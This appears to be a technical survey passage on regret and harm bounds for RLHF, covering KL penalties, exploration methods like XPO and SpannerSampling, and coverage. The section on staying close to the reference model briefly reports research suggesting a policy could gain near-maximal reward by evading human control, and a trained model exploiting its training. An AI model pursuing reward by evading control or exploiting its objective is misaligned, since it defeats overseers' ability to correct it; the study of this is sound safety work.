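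Developers could also apply inverse-gap weighting to a short list of responses sampled from the model. With 16 samples the calculation is trivial, but regret is then measured only against the best response on each list.

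## What a KL penalty does to regret

The learners described so far try to maximise reward alone. RLHF also penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model, from which reinforcement learning starts. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that human feedback covers only a tiny fraction of possible interactions, so a model that maximised a learned reward alone might learn tricks such as filling its answers with bold type and emoji. With the penalty included in the objective, regret can grow like log T instead of √T, and simple sampling can replace deliberate exploration. These are some of the most favourable bounds for language models, but they apply to a different definition of regret from the one used in the previous sections.

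### The penalised objective and its optimum

The penalty is based on the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the policy π and the reference model π_ref. For a given prompt, it is

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where the sum runs over all responses y. The unit is the nat. If a policy always gives one response, and the reference model gives that response once in 22,026 attempts, the divergence is ln 22,026, or 10 nats. It is infinite if the policy sometimes gives a response that the reference model never gives.

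The KL-regularized objective subtracts this divergence from the expected reward:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − KL(π, π_ref)/η,

where y is drawn from π. A large η means a weak penalty. Many papers write the weight 1/η as β.

The policy that maximises J is the reference model with every probability multiplied by exp(ηr(y)) and then rescaled:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(ηr(y)) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(ηr(y)).

To see why, solve this formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = [ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + ln Z]/η. Putting that into J makes the terms with π_ref cancel, and what remains is

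J(π) = (ln Z)/η − KL(π, π*)/η.

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the only optimum.

Suppose the reference model gives a good response (reward 1) 10% of the time and a bad one (reward 0) otherwise. With η = 2, the optimum multiplies the odds of a good response by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 45%. With η = 10, the probability is 99.96%. For any finite η, the optimum still gives some bad responses.

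### Why small errors cost so little

Regularized regret is the sum of J(π*) − J(πₜ) over all rounds, where πₜ is the learner's policy in round t. By the formula above, each term equals KL(πₜ, π*)/η. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on this identity.

The learner doesn't know r, so it uses an estimate in the formula for π*. An error in the estimate shifts the probabilities slightly, and the KL divergence between two similar policies is proportional to the square of the shift. If the errors are small, the regret in a round is about η/2 times their variance.

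Suppose two responses have equal rewards, the reference model gives them equally often, and η is 1. If the learner overestimates one response's reward by 0.1, it gives that response 52.5% of the time instead of 50%, and the regret for the round is 0.00125. An error of 0.01 causes a hundredth of that regret. Without a penalty, a learner that always gives the response with the higher estimated reward switches abruptly from one response to the other, and an error of 0.1 can cause regret of up to 0.1.

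After t rounds of scores, a typical estimation error is of order 1/√t. Over a million rounds, 1/√t sums to about 2,000, but its square, 1/t, sums to only about 14. Over T rounds, the first sum grows like √T and the second like ln T. Earlier analyses, including that of Xiong and colleagues, dropped the penalty terms from the calculation and added up the errors themselves, so they arrived at √T.

### Optimistic learners

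A related problem is finding a policy within ε of the optimum. Tiapkin and colleagues showed in 2023 that, for two simple classes of reinforcement learning problems, the number of rounds this takes can grow like 1/ε instead of 1/ε² when the objective includes the penalty. Zhao and colleagues proved the same 1/ε rate for contextual bandits in 2024, provided that the reference model covers the possible responses well. For N candidate reward functions, they also proved a lower bound of order η ln N/ε or ln N/ε², whichever is smaller, so the advantage disappears once η exceeds 1/ε.

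A year later, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, removed the coverage condition with an optimistic algorithm, KL-UCB. Like OFUL, it adds an uncertainty bonus to its reward estimate. But instead of giving the response with the highest total, it samples from the reference model reweighted by exp(η × total). Because the total is at least the true reward for every response, with high probability, the cost of a round is at most η times the mean squared error on the learner's own responses. The scores of those same responses reduce the error in later rounds. The regret is of order

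η × dimension × ln(NT/δ),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and the dimension is a version of the eluder dimension that adds up the sizes of the surprises instead of counting them. The theorem assumes realizability. Unlike OFUL's guarantee, it also requires prompts to be independent draws from one distribution, so it no longer applies when users change what they ask for.

For K responses with unrelated rewards and a single prompt, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, worked out almost exactly how regret depends on the penalty. Up to logarithms of K and 1/δ, a version of KL-UCB has regret of order

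- ηK ln² T under a strong penalty, where η is at most √(T/K);
- √(KT ln T) under a weaker one.

With 16 responses and a million rounds, the change occurs at η = 250. Above that value, the penalty has little effect and the problem is again an ordinary bandit problem.

Their lower bounds nearly match. Under a weak penalty, every algorithm has regret of order √(KT) on some problem, up to a factor of log K. Under a strong penalty, the regret is at least of order ηK ln(T/(η²K)). The proof of the second bound starts from a uniform reference model and gives half of the responses rewards slightly above or below 1/2. A near-optimal policy has to keep giving all K responses about equally often, so misjudging any response's reward adds to the regret. As in an ordinary bandit problem, the learner cannot reliably detect differences smaller than √(K/t) after t rounds. By the quadratic rule, its regret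 in round t is therefore about ηK/t, which sums to order ηK ln T over all rounds.

The KL penalty doesn't shorten the initial period in which a bound is vacuous, because K ln T drops below the worst case slightly later than √(KT) does. Logarithmic regret helps only after that period, which never ends for 500-token texts.

### Greedy sampling

An uncertainty bonus is hard to compute for a neural network. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* suggests leaving it out. Its algorithm samples from the reference model reweighted by the current reward estimate. Each round, a rater compares the sampled response with a second one drawn from the reference model.

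This works because, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, every reweighted policy gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times as often as the reference model does. The bounds hold because exp(ηr) and Z both lie between 1 and e^η. The learner therefore keeps trying every response that the optimum might favour, whatever its current estimate. The paper's stated regret bound is of order e^η × dimension × ln(NT/δ). Wang and colleagues traced the constants through its proof for Bradley–Terry preferences and found a factor of ηe^(2η) in place of e^η.

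They then removed the eluder dimension from the bound altogether. For direct scores, the argument has three steps:

1. The cost of a round is at most η times the mean squared error of the reward estimate under some policy in between the learner's and the optimum.
2. That policy gives no response more than e^(2η) times as often as any policy the learner used earlier. Its error is therefore at most e^(2η) times the average error over the past rounds, and the errors on all past rounds add up to at most 72 ln(2NT³/δ).
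3. The cost of round t is thus of order 1/t, and the sum over all rounds is of order ηe^(2η) ln T × ln(NT/δ).

The second step compares errors on past and present prompts, so it requires prompts from one fixed distribution. The theorem also assumes realizability and a reference model that gives every response positive probability. The rate is the same when the feedback consists of comparisons instead of scores.

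The constants are large but no longer astronomical. For 2^208 candidate reward functions, η = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 1.5 million after a million rounds, which is vacuous. After a billion rounds it is only 2.4 million, or 0.24% of the rounds. If N counts every setting of a billion-parameter reward model, the bound stays vacuous for about 2 × 10^14 rounds, which is about 550 years for a service with a billion prompts a day.

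The greedy bound gets worse quickly as the penalty weakens. KL-UCB has the better guarantee once e^(2η) ln T exceeds the eluder dimension. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small simulation with three prompts, three responses and values of η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, while KL-UCB did better under weak ones, where the greedy learner could get stuck on a poor response.

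### Constant regret for the top-ranked response

Part of regularized regret comes from the randomness of the policy rather than from ignorance about which response is best. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) separates the two by measuring regret only for the response that the current reward estimate ranks highest. For greedy learning from comparisons, the total of this regret stays below a constant, however long the run.

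The theorem assumes that, under every candidate reward function, the best response to each prompt beats all others by at least a fixed gap. Once the estimate is accurate enough to rank the responses correctly, further errors add no regret. Kang argues that developers can treat imperceptibly different responses as equal, but free text allows many paraphrases that differ slightly in quality. The comparator is also restricted to responses that have positive probability under the reference model. This excludes nothing for a language model that samples from all its tokens, since it gives every text some positive probability, but the constant in the regret bound depends on these probabilities, which can be tiny.

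That constant grows like e^(4ηBm)/γ², where m is the number of responses the rater compares and B is the largest absolute reward after subtracting the reference model's average. The term γ is the smallest loss in predictive accuracy from using a reward function that ranks the wrong response first. If the rater compares pairs and B = 1, the exponential is about 3,000 for η = 1 and 2 × 10^17 for η = 5. Even with η = 1 and γ = 0.01, the bound is tens of billions. Kang proves that γ is positive but doesn't give its value. The theorem defines accuracy on responses from the reference model, so if two reward functions differ only on responses with probability p, γ is at most of order p. For a combination lock with 500 symbols, p is 10^−2349.

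In Kang's simulation with six possible responses, regret stopped growing after about 100 rounds. Text has too many possible responses to search them all for the top-ranked one. Responses sampled only for comparison don't count towards regret, as in the earlier method for learning linear rewards from comparisons.

### From regularized regret to harm

A learner can have almost no regularized regret and still do nearly the maximum possible harm. In the combination lock with 500 symbols, a uniform reference model and η = 1, the regularized optimum multiplies the probability of the correct combination by about e, from 1/K to 2.7/K, so it almost never opens the lock. A learner that ignores all feedback and keeps using the reference model also fails almost every time, but its regularized regret is only 0.72/K per round. Ji and colleagues warn more generally that logarithmic regularized regret need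 not mean low ordinary regret.

A short calculation shows how much a bound on regularized regret implies about harm. It is an original derivation from the definitions above, not a published theorem, and so are the numbers in the rest of this discussion of harm. Let π_c be any comparator and let D be its average KL divergence from the reference model. Since π* maximises J, the sum of J(π_c) − J(πₜ) over all rounds is at most the regularized regret. Writing out both values of J and dropping the learner's own penalty, which only helps, gives

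ordinary regret ≤ regularized regret + T × D/η.

The second term is the regret added by learning a different objective. It falls as η grows, while the bounds on regularized regret rise, so η has to balance the two. The table shows the result, without constants.

| Source of the bound | Regularized regret | Choice of η | Ordinary regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | ηK ln² T | √(TD/K) / ln T | √(KTD) × ln T |
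| Zhao and colleagues | η × dimension × ln(NT) | √(TD / (dimension × ln(NT))) | √(dimension × TD × ln(NT)) |
| Wang and colleagues | ηe^(2η) ln T × ln(NT) | (ln T)/4 | about 4DT / ln T |

The bound in the first row again includes the factor √K, which is unavoidable because no algorithm can beat the lower bound of √(KT)/20 for ordinary regret. The bound in the second row is the familiar rate for optimistic learners, multiplied by √D. Neither bound is still logarithmic after the conversion. If no candidate reward function is exactly right, Hong and colleagues' bound also has a term proportional to ηT, which no choice of η can remove.

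The regret in the third row no longer depends on K or the eluder dimension, but it is almost proportional to T. The factor e^(2η) has to stay well below T, so η can grow only like ln T. At η = (ln T)/4, this factor is √T, and for large T nearly all the regret comes from the term TD/η. The average harm beyond the comparator's then falls like 4D/ln T. Raising η towards its limit of (ln T)/2 would at most halve this.

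Suppose the reference model gives a harmless response once in 22,026 attempts and a response with harm 1 otherwise. The comparator is the reference model restricted to its harmless responses, and its KL divergence from the reference model is D = 10 nats. After a million rounds, 4D/ln T is 2.9, almost three times the worst possible average harm. After a billion rounds, it is still 1.9. It falls below 1 after about 2 × 10^17 rounds and reaches 0.1 after about 10^174.

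The harm itself can be large, not just the bound on it. With η set for a million rounds, about 3.45, the optimum of the penalised objective multiplies the odds of a harmless response by 32, but still gives one only once in about 700 attempts. A learner with zero regularized regret would therefore do more than 998,000 units of harm. The optimum becomes mostly harmless only when η exceeds D. In this example, harm falls fairly suddenly as η grows, but it can fall slowly if harm varies by degrees. For instance, if a fraction h^10 of the reference model's responses have harm below h, the optimum's average harm is about 10/η when η is large, so an average of 0.1 requires η = 100.

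The formula is more useful when the comparator is close to the reference model. If the reference model is harmless 90.5% of the time, the comparator restricted to harmless responses is only 0.1 nats away. With 2^208 candidate reward functions, a billion rounds and η = 1.5, greedy sampling is guaranteed an average harm of at most 0.077. The reference model itself averages 0.095, so the guarantee is only a slight improvement.

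### Staying close as a safety aim

Developers may not want the model to compete with a distant comparator. If they trust the reference model, they can use the penalty to prevent reinforcement learning from introducing new dangers. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) call this approach reasonable because very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the reference model remain very unlikely.

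The ratio property behind greedy sampling is that, for rewards between 0 and 1, no reweighted policy gives any response more than e^η times as often as the reference model does. Its average harm is therefore at most e^η times the reference model's. If η = 1 and the reference model's average harm is 0.001 per prompt, the total harm over a million prompts is at most about 2,718. This bound requires no exploration. It holds for each prompt separately, so it still applies when users change what they ask for, and it holds even if the reward estimate is wrong.

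The same property limits improvement, because the reweighted policy gives every response at least e^(−η) times as often as the reference model does. With η = 1, it retains at least 37% of the reference model's harm, or 368 units in this example. A larger η lowers this minimum, which lets the model unlearn more, but it raises the upper limit by the same factor. At η = 10, the upper limit is 22,026 times the reference model's harm. Staying close to the reference model is therefore a good safety argument when that model already does little harm, but a poor one when it has to learn to avoid most of its harmful responses.

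The upper limit also assumes that training finds the reweighted policy exactly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust the penalty's weight during training to keep the divergence near a target. A divergence target alone is a much weaker safeguard, because a policy 10 nats from the reference model could give a response about three-quarters of the time even if the reference model gives it once in a million. The paper also argues that the penalty doesn't protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, meaning that extremely large errors are not rare enough. The factor exp(ηr) has no upper limit if rewards have none.

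Cohen and colleagues raise the deeper objection that the reference model is usually a prediction of what trusted people would write, rather than the trusted policy itself. A good predictor gives reasonable probability to everything those people do, but it may also give some probability to things they would never do. Suppose the people never take a certain action and the model takes it 0.5% of the time. The people and a new policy that copies the model are then both close to the model in KL divergence, but the new policy's KL divergence from the people is infinite.

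This matters most in unfamiliar situations, where an ideal predictor cannot rule out simple behaviours that it has never had a chance to observe. The researchers prove that, after an unprecedented event, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible reward while staying close to such a predictor. How far the policy must diverge from the predictor depends on the length of the shortest description of the event and the goal, and on a similar measure of the predictor's history. More training data alone does not reduce this divergence. If nearly maximal reward is possible only by evading human control, the penalty might not prevent that. The theorem concerns an idealised predictor that nobody can compute. When the researchers trained a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, with reinforcement learning, it exploited the same inability to rule out simple behaviour, with a result they call bad but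 not catastrophic. They propose using a reference model that asks for help when uncertain, but had no practical version to test.

Current training methods may not keep the reference model fixed either. *ARMOR* (2026) found that, in long training runs, tying the policy to the original base model made performance deteriorate rapidly, so its main experiments used the best model so far as the reference. Each time developers replace the reference model with the newly trained one, the probability of a response can change by another factor of e^η. After ten replacements with η = 1, a response could be 22,026 times as likely as it was under the original model. *ARMOR* treats a weight of 1, which corresponds to η = 1, as extreme, although the meaning of that number depends on the scale of the rewards.

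## Coverage and the exploration it makes necessary

A learner that collects scores only for its own samples may take a very long time to find a good response if the reference model rarely produces one. Deliberately searching for informative responses can shorten that time, but the search takes computation, sometimes an enormous amount.

### The coverage coefficient

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define the coverage coefficient of a policy π* as the largest ratio between its probability for a response and the reference model's, over all prompts x and responses y:

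C = max π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x).

If C is 1,000 and π* gives a good response 90% of the time, the reference model must give one at least 0.09% of the time. The first good response then appears within about 1,100 samples on average. C is therefore roughly the number of samples needed to find a good response by chance. It can overstate that number, because one unimportant response with a large ratio, or one unusual prompt, can make C large.

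The policy π* is usually the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. If the penalty has weight β = 1/η and rewards span a range R, the optimum's coverage coefficient is at most exp(R/β). For R = 1, the square of this upper bound is the factor e^(2η) in the greedy-sampling bound of Wang and colleagues.

Exploration is passive if the learner requests scores only for responses sampled from its current policy, and active if it chooses responses because it would learn something new from their scores.

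### Passive exploration with two responses

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. If a policy π is optimal for some reward function r, then

r(y) − r(y′) = β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β ln[π(y′)/π_ref(y′)].

DPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula and picks the policy that makes the raters' choices most likely. Online DPO repeats this every round with a new comparison between two responses from the current policy.

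*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this fails. A single prompt has two responses, *a* with reward 1 and *b* with reward 1/2. The reference model produces *a* with probability exp(−1/(8β)), which is about one in 268,000 at β = 0.01. The learner has only two candidate policies, the reference model and the true optimum, which produces *a* almost every time.

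In the first round, both samples are almost certainly b. The rater compares b with itself, and the result fits both candidates equally well, so DPO can keep the reference model. The same happens in the next round. The chance that a doesn't appear in ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds (about 134,000) is roughly 37%. If it doesn't, the policy stays at least 1/8 below the optimum of the penalised objective throughout those rounds. The shortfall here is nearly 3/8, since always giving a would add almost 1/2 to the reward and incur a penalty of 1/8.

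A β of 0.01 is realistic. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) notes that the best values reported for InstructGPT were around 0.01 and 0.02. At β = 0.005, the corresponding example lasts about 36 billion rounds, because its reference model gives *a* even more rarely.

The problem is easy, and the delay comes from how the learner collects data. EXP3, run on the two candidate policies with direct scores, would have an expected regret of at most about 610 over the same 134,000 rounds. Online DPO's regret, counting one response per round, is about 67,000 if *a* never appears.

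Xie and colleagues also show that every reference model has this weakness for some reward function. They give reward 1 to the least likely of K responses and 0 to the others. For K up to exp(1/(8β)), online DPO then has a constant chance of staying 1/8 below the optimum for K/2 rounds. Trained language models show the same pattern. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with no initial probability of a target behaviour failed to learn it from sparse rewards.

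### The XPO bonus

Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), the method that Xie and colleagues propose, changes one line of online DPO's training objective. Each round, a rater compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference model. The learner then picks the policy that minimises

DPO loss + α Σ ln π(ỹᵢ),

where the ỹᵢ are the reference model's responses so far and α is a positive number. The added term is lower for policies that rarely give those responses, so it moves probability towards less familiar ones.

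This is a form of optimism, like the uncertainty bonus in OFUL. By the formula for the penalised optimum, β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] equals r(y) − V, where V is the objective's maximum value. If the optimal policy gave a typical response much less often than the reference model does, V would be well above that response's reward, so better responses would have to exist. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO prefers the one that implies the highest V.

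In the two-response example, the reference model and the optimum fit the first comparison equally well. The log-probability of b is about 0 under the reference model and about −37.5 under the optimum, so XPO switches to the optimum and gives response a in the second round. Raters prefer a to b 62% of the time, and further comparisons gradually confirm the choice. If a had been the worse response, these comparisons would have led the learner back to b, but only after some users had received a.

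XPO gets within ε of the optimum after a number of rounds of order

e^(4R) × coverability × ln N / ε²,

ignoring smaller factors, where N is the number of candidate policies. Coverability is the coverage coefficient for the whole class of policies, measured against the best possible sampling distribution instead of the reference model. For a single prompt, it equals the sum over responses of the highest probability that any candidate gives them. This is the sum that limits the variance of EXP4, and it is never larger than K or N. In the example it is about 2, while the coverage coefficient is about 268,000.

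XPO therefore does not depend on the reference model's coverage, but it still cannot solve a combination lock efficiently, because a class with one policy for each of K combinations has coverability K. The theorem also assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy and that prompts come from one fixed distribution.

The bound has no factor of exp(1/β), so developers can make β very small and obtain a guarantee for ordinary reward. Bounds on regularized regret often don't provide this guarantee. However, the added term makes the training objective non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimise as β falls.

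### Few ratings or little computation

Foster and colleagues measure statistical efficiency by the number of responses that somebody has to score, and computational efficiency by the number that the learner samples from a model, scored or not. Their policies reweight the reference model by exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β), where φ is a d-dimensional embedding, as in the linear reward model.

Online DPO uses as many ratings as samples, because raters see every sample. It can need about min{C, exp(R/β)} scored responses to get within a fixed distance of the optimum, even when d is small. XPO needs only about d²/ε² scored responses, whatever the reference model's coverage. But Foster and colleagues prove that in their framework every algorithm, active or passive, needs a number of samples that grows with C in the same way. Active exploration can therefore reduce the number of ratings, but finding a rare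 response still takes many samples.

The proof uses a problem in which the learner must find one good response that the reference model rarely gives. The learner can obtain responses only by sampling from a policy with some weights θ. Unless θ points almost exactly in the right direction, the policy rarely gives that response either. The learner can either try directions one after another, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d, or draw about C samples from the reference model.

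For R = 1, the theorem states that the learner must either have at least an eighth of all possible responses scored or draw at least on the order of

min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C}

samples. For an embedding of 4,096 dimensions, the first two expressions are equal at β = 1/16, where both are about 3,000, and at any other β one of them is smaller. Ignoring the constant, the theorem therefore never demands more than about 3,000 samples at that size. It proves that the dependence on coverage is unavoidable for large enough embeddings, but the search for a particular model could be harder or easier than this.

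A response that the learner samples and discards reaches nobody, but one that it sends out for a rating may reach a user and cause harm. If computation is plentiful, an algorithm that uses many samples and few ratings is therefore safer. Ratings are often more expensive than samples too, and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports large gains in data efficiency from exploration guided by uncertainty about rewards.

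### SpannerSampling

SpannerSampling, the algorithm of Foster and colleagues, keeps the number of ratings small and lets only the number of samples grow with coverage. Its first phase builds a set of informative comparisons, the spanner:

1. A prompt arrives, and the learner draws many pairs of responses from the reference model.
2. For each pair, it checks whether the difference between the two embeddings points in a direction that earlier pairs have hardly covered.
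3. When it finds such a pair, it requests scores for both responses, adds the pair to the spanner and moves on to the next prompt.

As with OFUL, the learner can find only a limited number of new directions in a d-dimensional space. Drawing ten times as many samples makes the learner less likely to miss a rare but important direction, without raising the limit on the number of ratings.

In the second phase, the learner repeatedly fits θ to all the scores so far and requests scores for two more responses to a new prompt. It draws one response from the reference model and the other from the reference model reweighted by predicted reward. In the reweighting, it sets the predicted difference between the two responses to zero if the spanner does not cover the direction of that difference. This truncation prevents a wrong prediction in an unfamiliar direction from dominating the policy. It also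 keeps the new policy's probability ratios within about C for most prompts.

The learner draws from the reweighted policy by rejection sampling. It samples responses from the reference model and keeps each one with a probability proportional to exp(predicted reward/β), which takes about C attempts per response kept. The algorithm needs a value for C in advance to set the rejection rule.

Up to logarithmic factors, the number of scored responses is R²d²/(β · min{ε, β}), and the number of samples is the square of that number multiplied by C × R²/β². With R = 1, β = 0.1, d = 50 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 2.5 million scored responses and, if C is 1,000, about 6 × 10^17 samples, which would take 1.7 million years at a billion samples a day. Foster and colleagues leave open whether this can be improved. The finished policy also takes a lot of computation to run, because each answer still requires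 about C drafts from the reference model.

The guarantee covers the average quality of the final policy on prompts from a fixed distribution, so it isn't a regret bound for users who change what they ask for. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) describes a method that also explores at the sampling stage, using the model's internal representations. Foster and colleagues show that, under a further assumption about the optimal policy, exploring token by token replaces C with a token-level coefficient that can be exponentially smaller.

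### Exploring only with trained policies

Adding a bonus to the training objective, as XPO does, is much simpler than filtering samples. XPO draws every response it submits for rating directly from some policy in the class. Foster and colleagues call this kind of exploration "proper" and prove that no proper algorithm can always achieve both few ratings and a running time polynomial in d, 1/ε and even exp(1/β). The proof relies on the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in complexity theory that certain logic problems take exponential time.

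The proof turns a logic problem into an exploration problem. Each response corresponds to a clause of a formula, and the weights θ correspond to an assignment of true or false to the formula's variables. A policy gives a useless response almost every time unless its weights satisfy a large fraction of the clauses. The learner must therefore come close to solving the logic problem to find a policy worth exploring with.

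SpannerSampling avoids this difficulty because it can pick out the informative responses from many samples of the reference model, so it does not need a single policy in the class that samples them. The hardness result concerns the worst case and does not show that XPO fails on ordinary tasks. But it does rule out a general proof that a better training objective can make this kind of exploration both computationally efficient and reliable.

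### When preferences saturate

XPO's bound still contains e^(4R), which grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, R. Rewards between 0 and 1 avoid the problem, but in the Bradley–Terry model they allow only weak preferences. If raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 99.9% of the time, the two answers' rewards must differ by about 6.9.

The Bradley–Terry curve is almost flat when rewards differ greatly. Suppose that a bad response has reward 0, a decent one 8 and an excellent one 10. The bad response beats the decent one about once in 3,000 comparisons and the excellent one about once in 22,000. Telling the decent and excellent responses apart by comparing each with the bad one therefore takes thousands of comparisons. The excellent response beats the decent one 88% of the time, so a few dozen direct comparisons are usually enough.

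*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this observation in an algorithm called SE-POPO. The algorithm runs in about R stages, and in each one the learner's responses compete with those of a fixed opponent. The first opponent is the reference model, and the policy learned in each stage becomes the next opponent. The exploration bonus favors responses with a high predicted win rate instead of a high predicted reward. Even against a poor opponent, the learner can improve by a constant amount, and after about R stages the opponent is good enough for comparisons to be informative. When a response's reward exceeds the opponent's by at most 1, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate, so the exponential factor disappears.

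The number of samples is of order dR⁷ ln N/ε², where N is now the number of candidate reward functions. The table compares the factors that depend on R, leaving out constants and smaller factors.

| Reward range R | Best response preferred to worst | XPO, e^(4R) | SE-POPO, R⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 55 | 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 490 million | about 78,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 2 × 10^17 | 10 million |

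The main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in a known embedding of the prompt and both responses, although Chen and colleagues also describe a more general version. It also requires a very small β and a moderate KL divergence between the best policy and the reference model. That divergence is at most ln C, so coverage still matters, but only logarithmically. In tests on a model with 8 billion parameters, SE-POPO's win rate was about one percentage point higher than that of passive online DPO.

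Li and Yan show that the exponential factors in earlier methods reflect how the methods can behave, not just a weakness of the proofs. In one of their examples, the bonus used by VPO, a method by Cen and colleagues, can prevent learning even though coverage is excellent. VPO draws both responses from the current policy, and its bonus favours reward functions under which a large improvement over a fixed calibration policy is possible. In the example, the reference model gives each of three responses, one good and two bad, a third of the time, while the calibration policy mostly gives the good one. If the good response doesn't appear in the first round, the bonus leads the learner to assume that the bad ones might be far better. The learner then compares the two bad responses with each other, which reveals nothing about how either compares with the good one. With a probability of at least 16%,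 this continues for ½·exp(R/β) rounds, or about 11,000 at R = 1 and β = 0.1.

Another example involves XPO, which compares every new response with one from the reference model. If the reference model nearly always gives a bad response, two better responses will each win almost every comparison, so the learner may be unable to rank them for about ½·e^R rounds.

Li and Yan's own method compares responses from the two most recent policies, so the opponent improves along with the learner. Its regret is of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with only polynomial dependence on the reward range and the number of responses, K. At β = 0.01 the exponent is about 0.502, close to the 0.5 of √T. Poor coverage adds only a factor of κ^β, where κ measures how much more often the reference model gives a worse response than a clearly better one. At the same β, this factor is 1.15 when κ is a million. But the result applies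 only to a single prompt, and even with no KL penalty the bound is vacuous for about the first K⁴ rounds. That is about 65,000 rounds for 16 responses and 10^9396 for texts of 500 tokens.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that gives a larger bonus to pairs of responses that differ in ways past comparisons have rarely covered. Its regret bound improves when the collected comparisons are diverse, but still grows exponentially with the size of the reward weights.

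### Smoothed regret

A learner can avoid searching for rare responses by leaving them out of the comparison. *Infinite Action Contextual Bandits with Reusable Data Exhaust* (2023) defines smoothed regret, which compares the learner only with policies whose probability for any response is at most τ times that of a fixed base distribution. If the base distribution is the reference model, these are exactly the policies with a coverage coefficient of at most τ. The best of these policies concentrates on the least harmful 1/τ of the reference model's responses.

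*Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret* (2022) gives an algorithm, SmoothIGW, whose smoothed regret grows like √(τT) however many responses are possible. τ replaces K as the effective number of options. With N candidate reward functions, one of them correct, the rate is √(τT ln N). For τ = 100 and 2^208 candidates, this rate gives a bound of about 120,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants.

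Whether this limits harm depends on how often the reference model is harmless. If it gives a harmless response to every prompt at least 1% of the time, some comparator with τ = 100 does no harm, so the regret bound also bounds total harm. But the earlier reference model is harmless only once in 22,026 attempts, so no comparator with τ = 100 can be harmless more than 0.45% of the time. A learner with zero smoothed regret could still do more than 995,000 units of harm in a million rounds. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) points out that a smoothed comparator cannot concentrate on the best options when they are rare.

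Developers can raise τ to 22,026, which makes the best comparator harmless again. The bound is then vacuous for about the first 3.2 million rounds, but after a billion rounds it limits the average harm to about 0.056. For the same reference model, the guarantee for greedy sampling under a KL penalty was still vacuous after a billion rounds. SmoothIGW has the better guarantee here because it explores more widely, which also means that users receive more of the responses it is still testing. For a combination lock, τ would have to equal K.

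Smoothing weakens a regret guarantee less when many similar responses are nearly as good as the best one. *Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (2019) shows that a bound on smoothed regret implies one on ordinary regret if rewards change only gradually around the best actions. For text, the corresponding condition is that paraphrases of similar quality to the best response have a combined probability of at least 1/τ under the reference model. A polite refusal may meet this condition, but a long proof that fails if a single step is wrong probably does not.

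## Responses that training almost never samples

A learner that scores only its own samples learns very little about responses it almost never gives. Some of these would be better than its usual responses and others would be harmful, and the two kinds affect total harm very differently.

### Missed improvements and rare harms

Suppose a model gives a certain response with probability p in each round. The chance that the response doesn't appear in n rounds is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). After 1/p rounds, this chance is still about 37%.

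If a rarely sampled response is better than the usual one, every round without it adds to the regret. If it is harmful, its rarity limits its expected contribution to total harm over T rounds to at most T × p × ρ, where p is the probability of sampling it in each round and ρ is the most that any single decision can matter, as in the low-stakes setting.

The table compares the two cases over a million rounds. The usual response has harm 0.5 and the rare good one has harm 0. The learner switches permanently to the good response as soon as it samples it. The rare harmful response has harm 1, and its probability never changes.

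| Probability p | Chance that the response never appears | Expected regret from missing a good response | Expected harm from a harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | almost 0 | about 500 | 1,000 |
| 10^−6 | 37% | about 316,000 | 1 |
| 10^−9 | 99.9% | about 500,000 | 0.001 |

The rarer a response is, the more is lost by missing it if it is an improvement, and the less it matters if it is harmful. The claim about harmful responses holds only when the stakes are low. If one harmful response did as much damage as a million ordinary ones, then at p = 10^−6 its expected harm over a million samples would be a million units, and it would have a 63% chance of occurring at least once.

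The probability p must also be the total probability of all harmful responses. If a model could give 10,000 different harmful responses, each with probability 10^−6, then 1% of its responses would be harmful. Scoring one of them would not necessarily make the others less likely.

### Base models given many attempts

Mathematics and programming problems are convenient for testing what training does to rare good responses, because a computer can check the answers. Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but the chance falls to 23% if it succeeds in only 0.1% of attempts. A model that fails all 256 times may therefore still be able to solve the problem.

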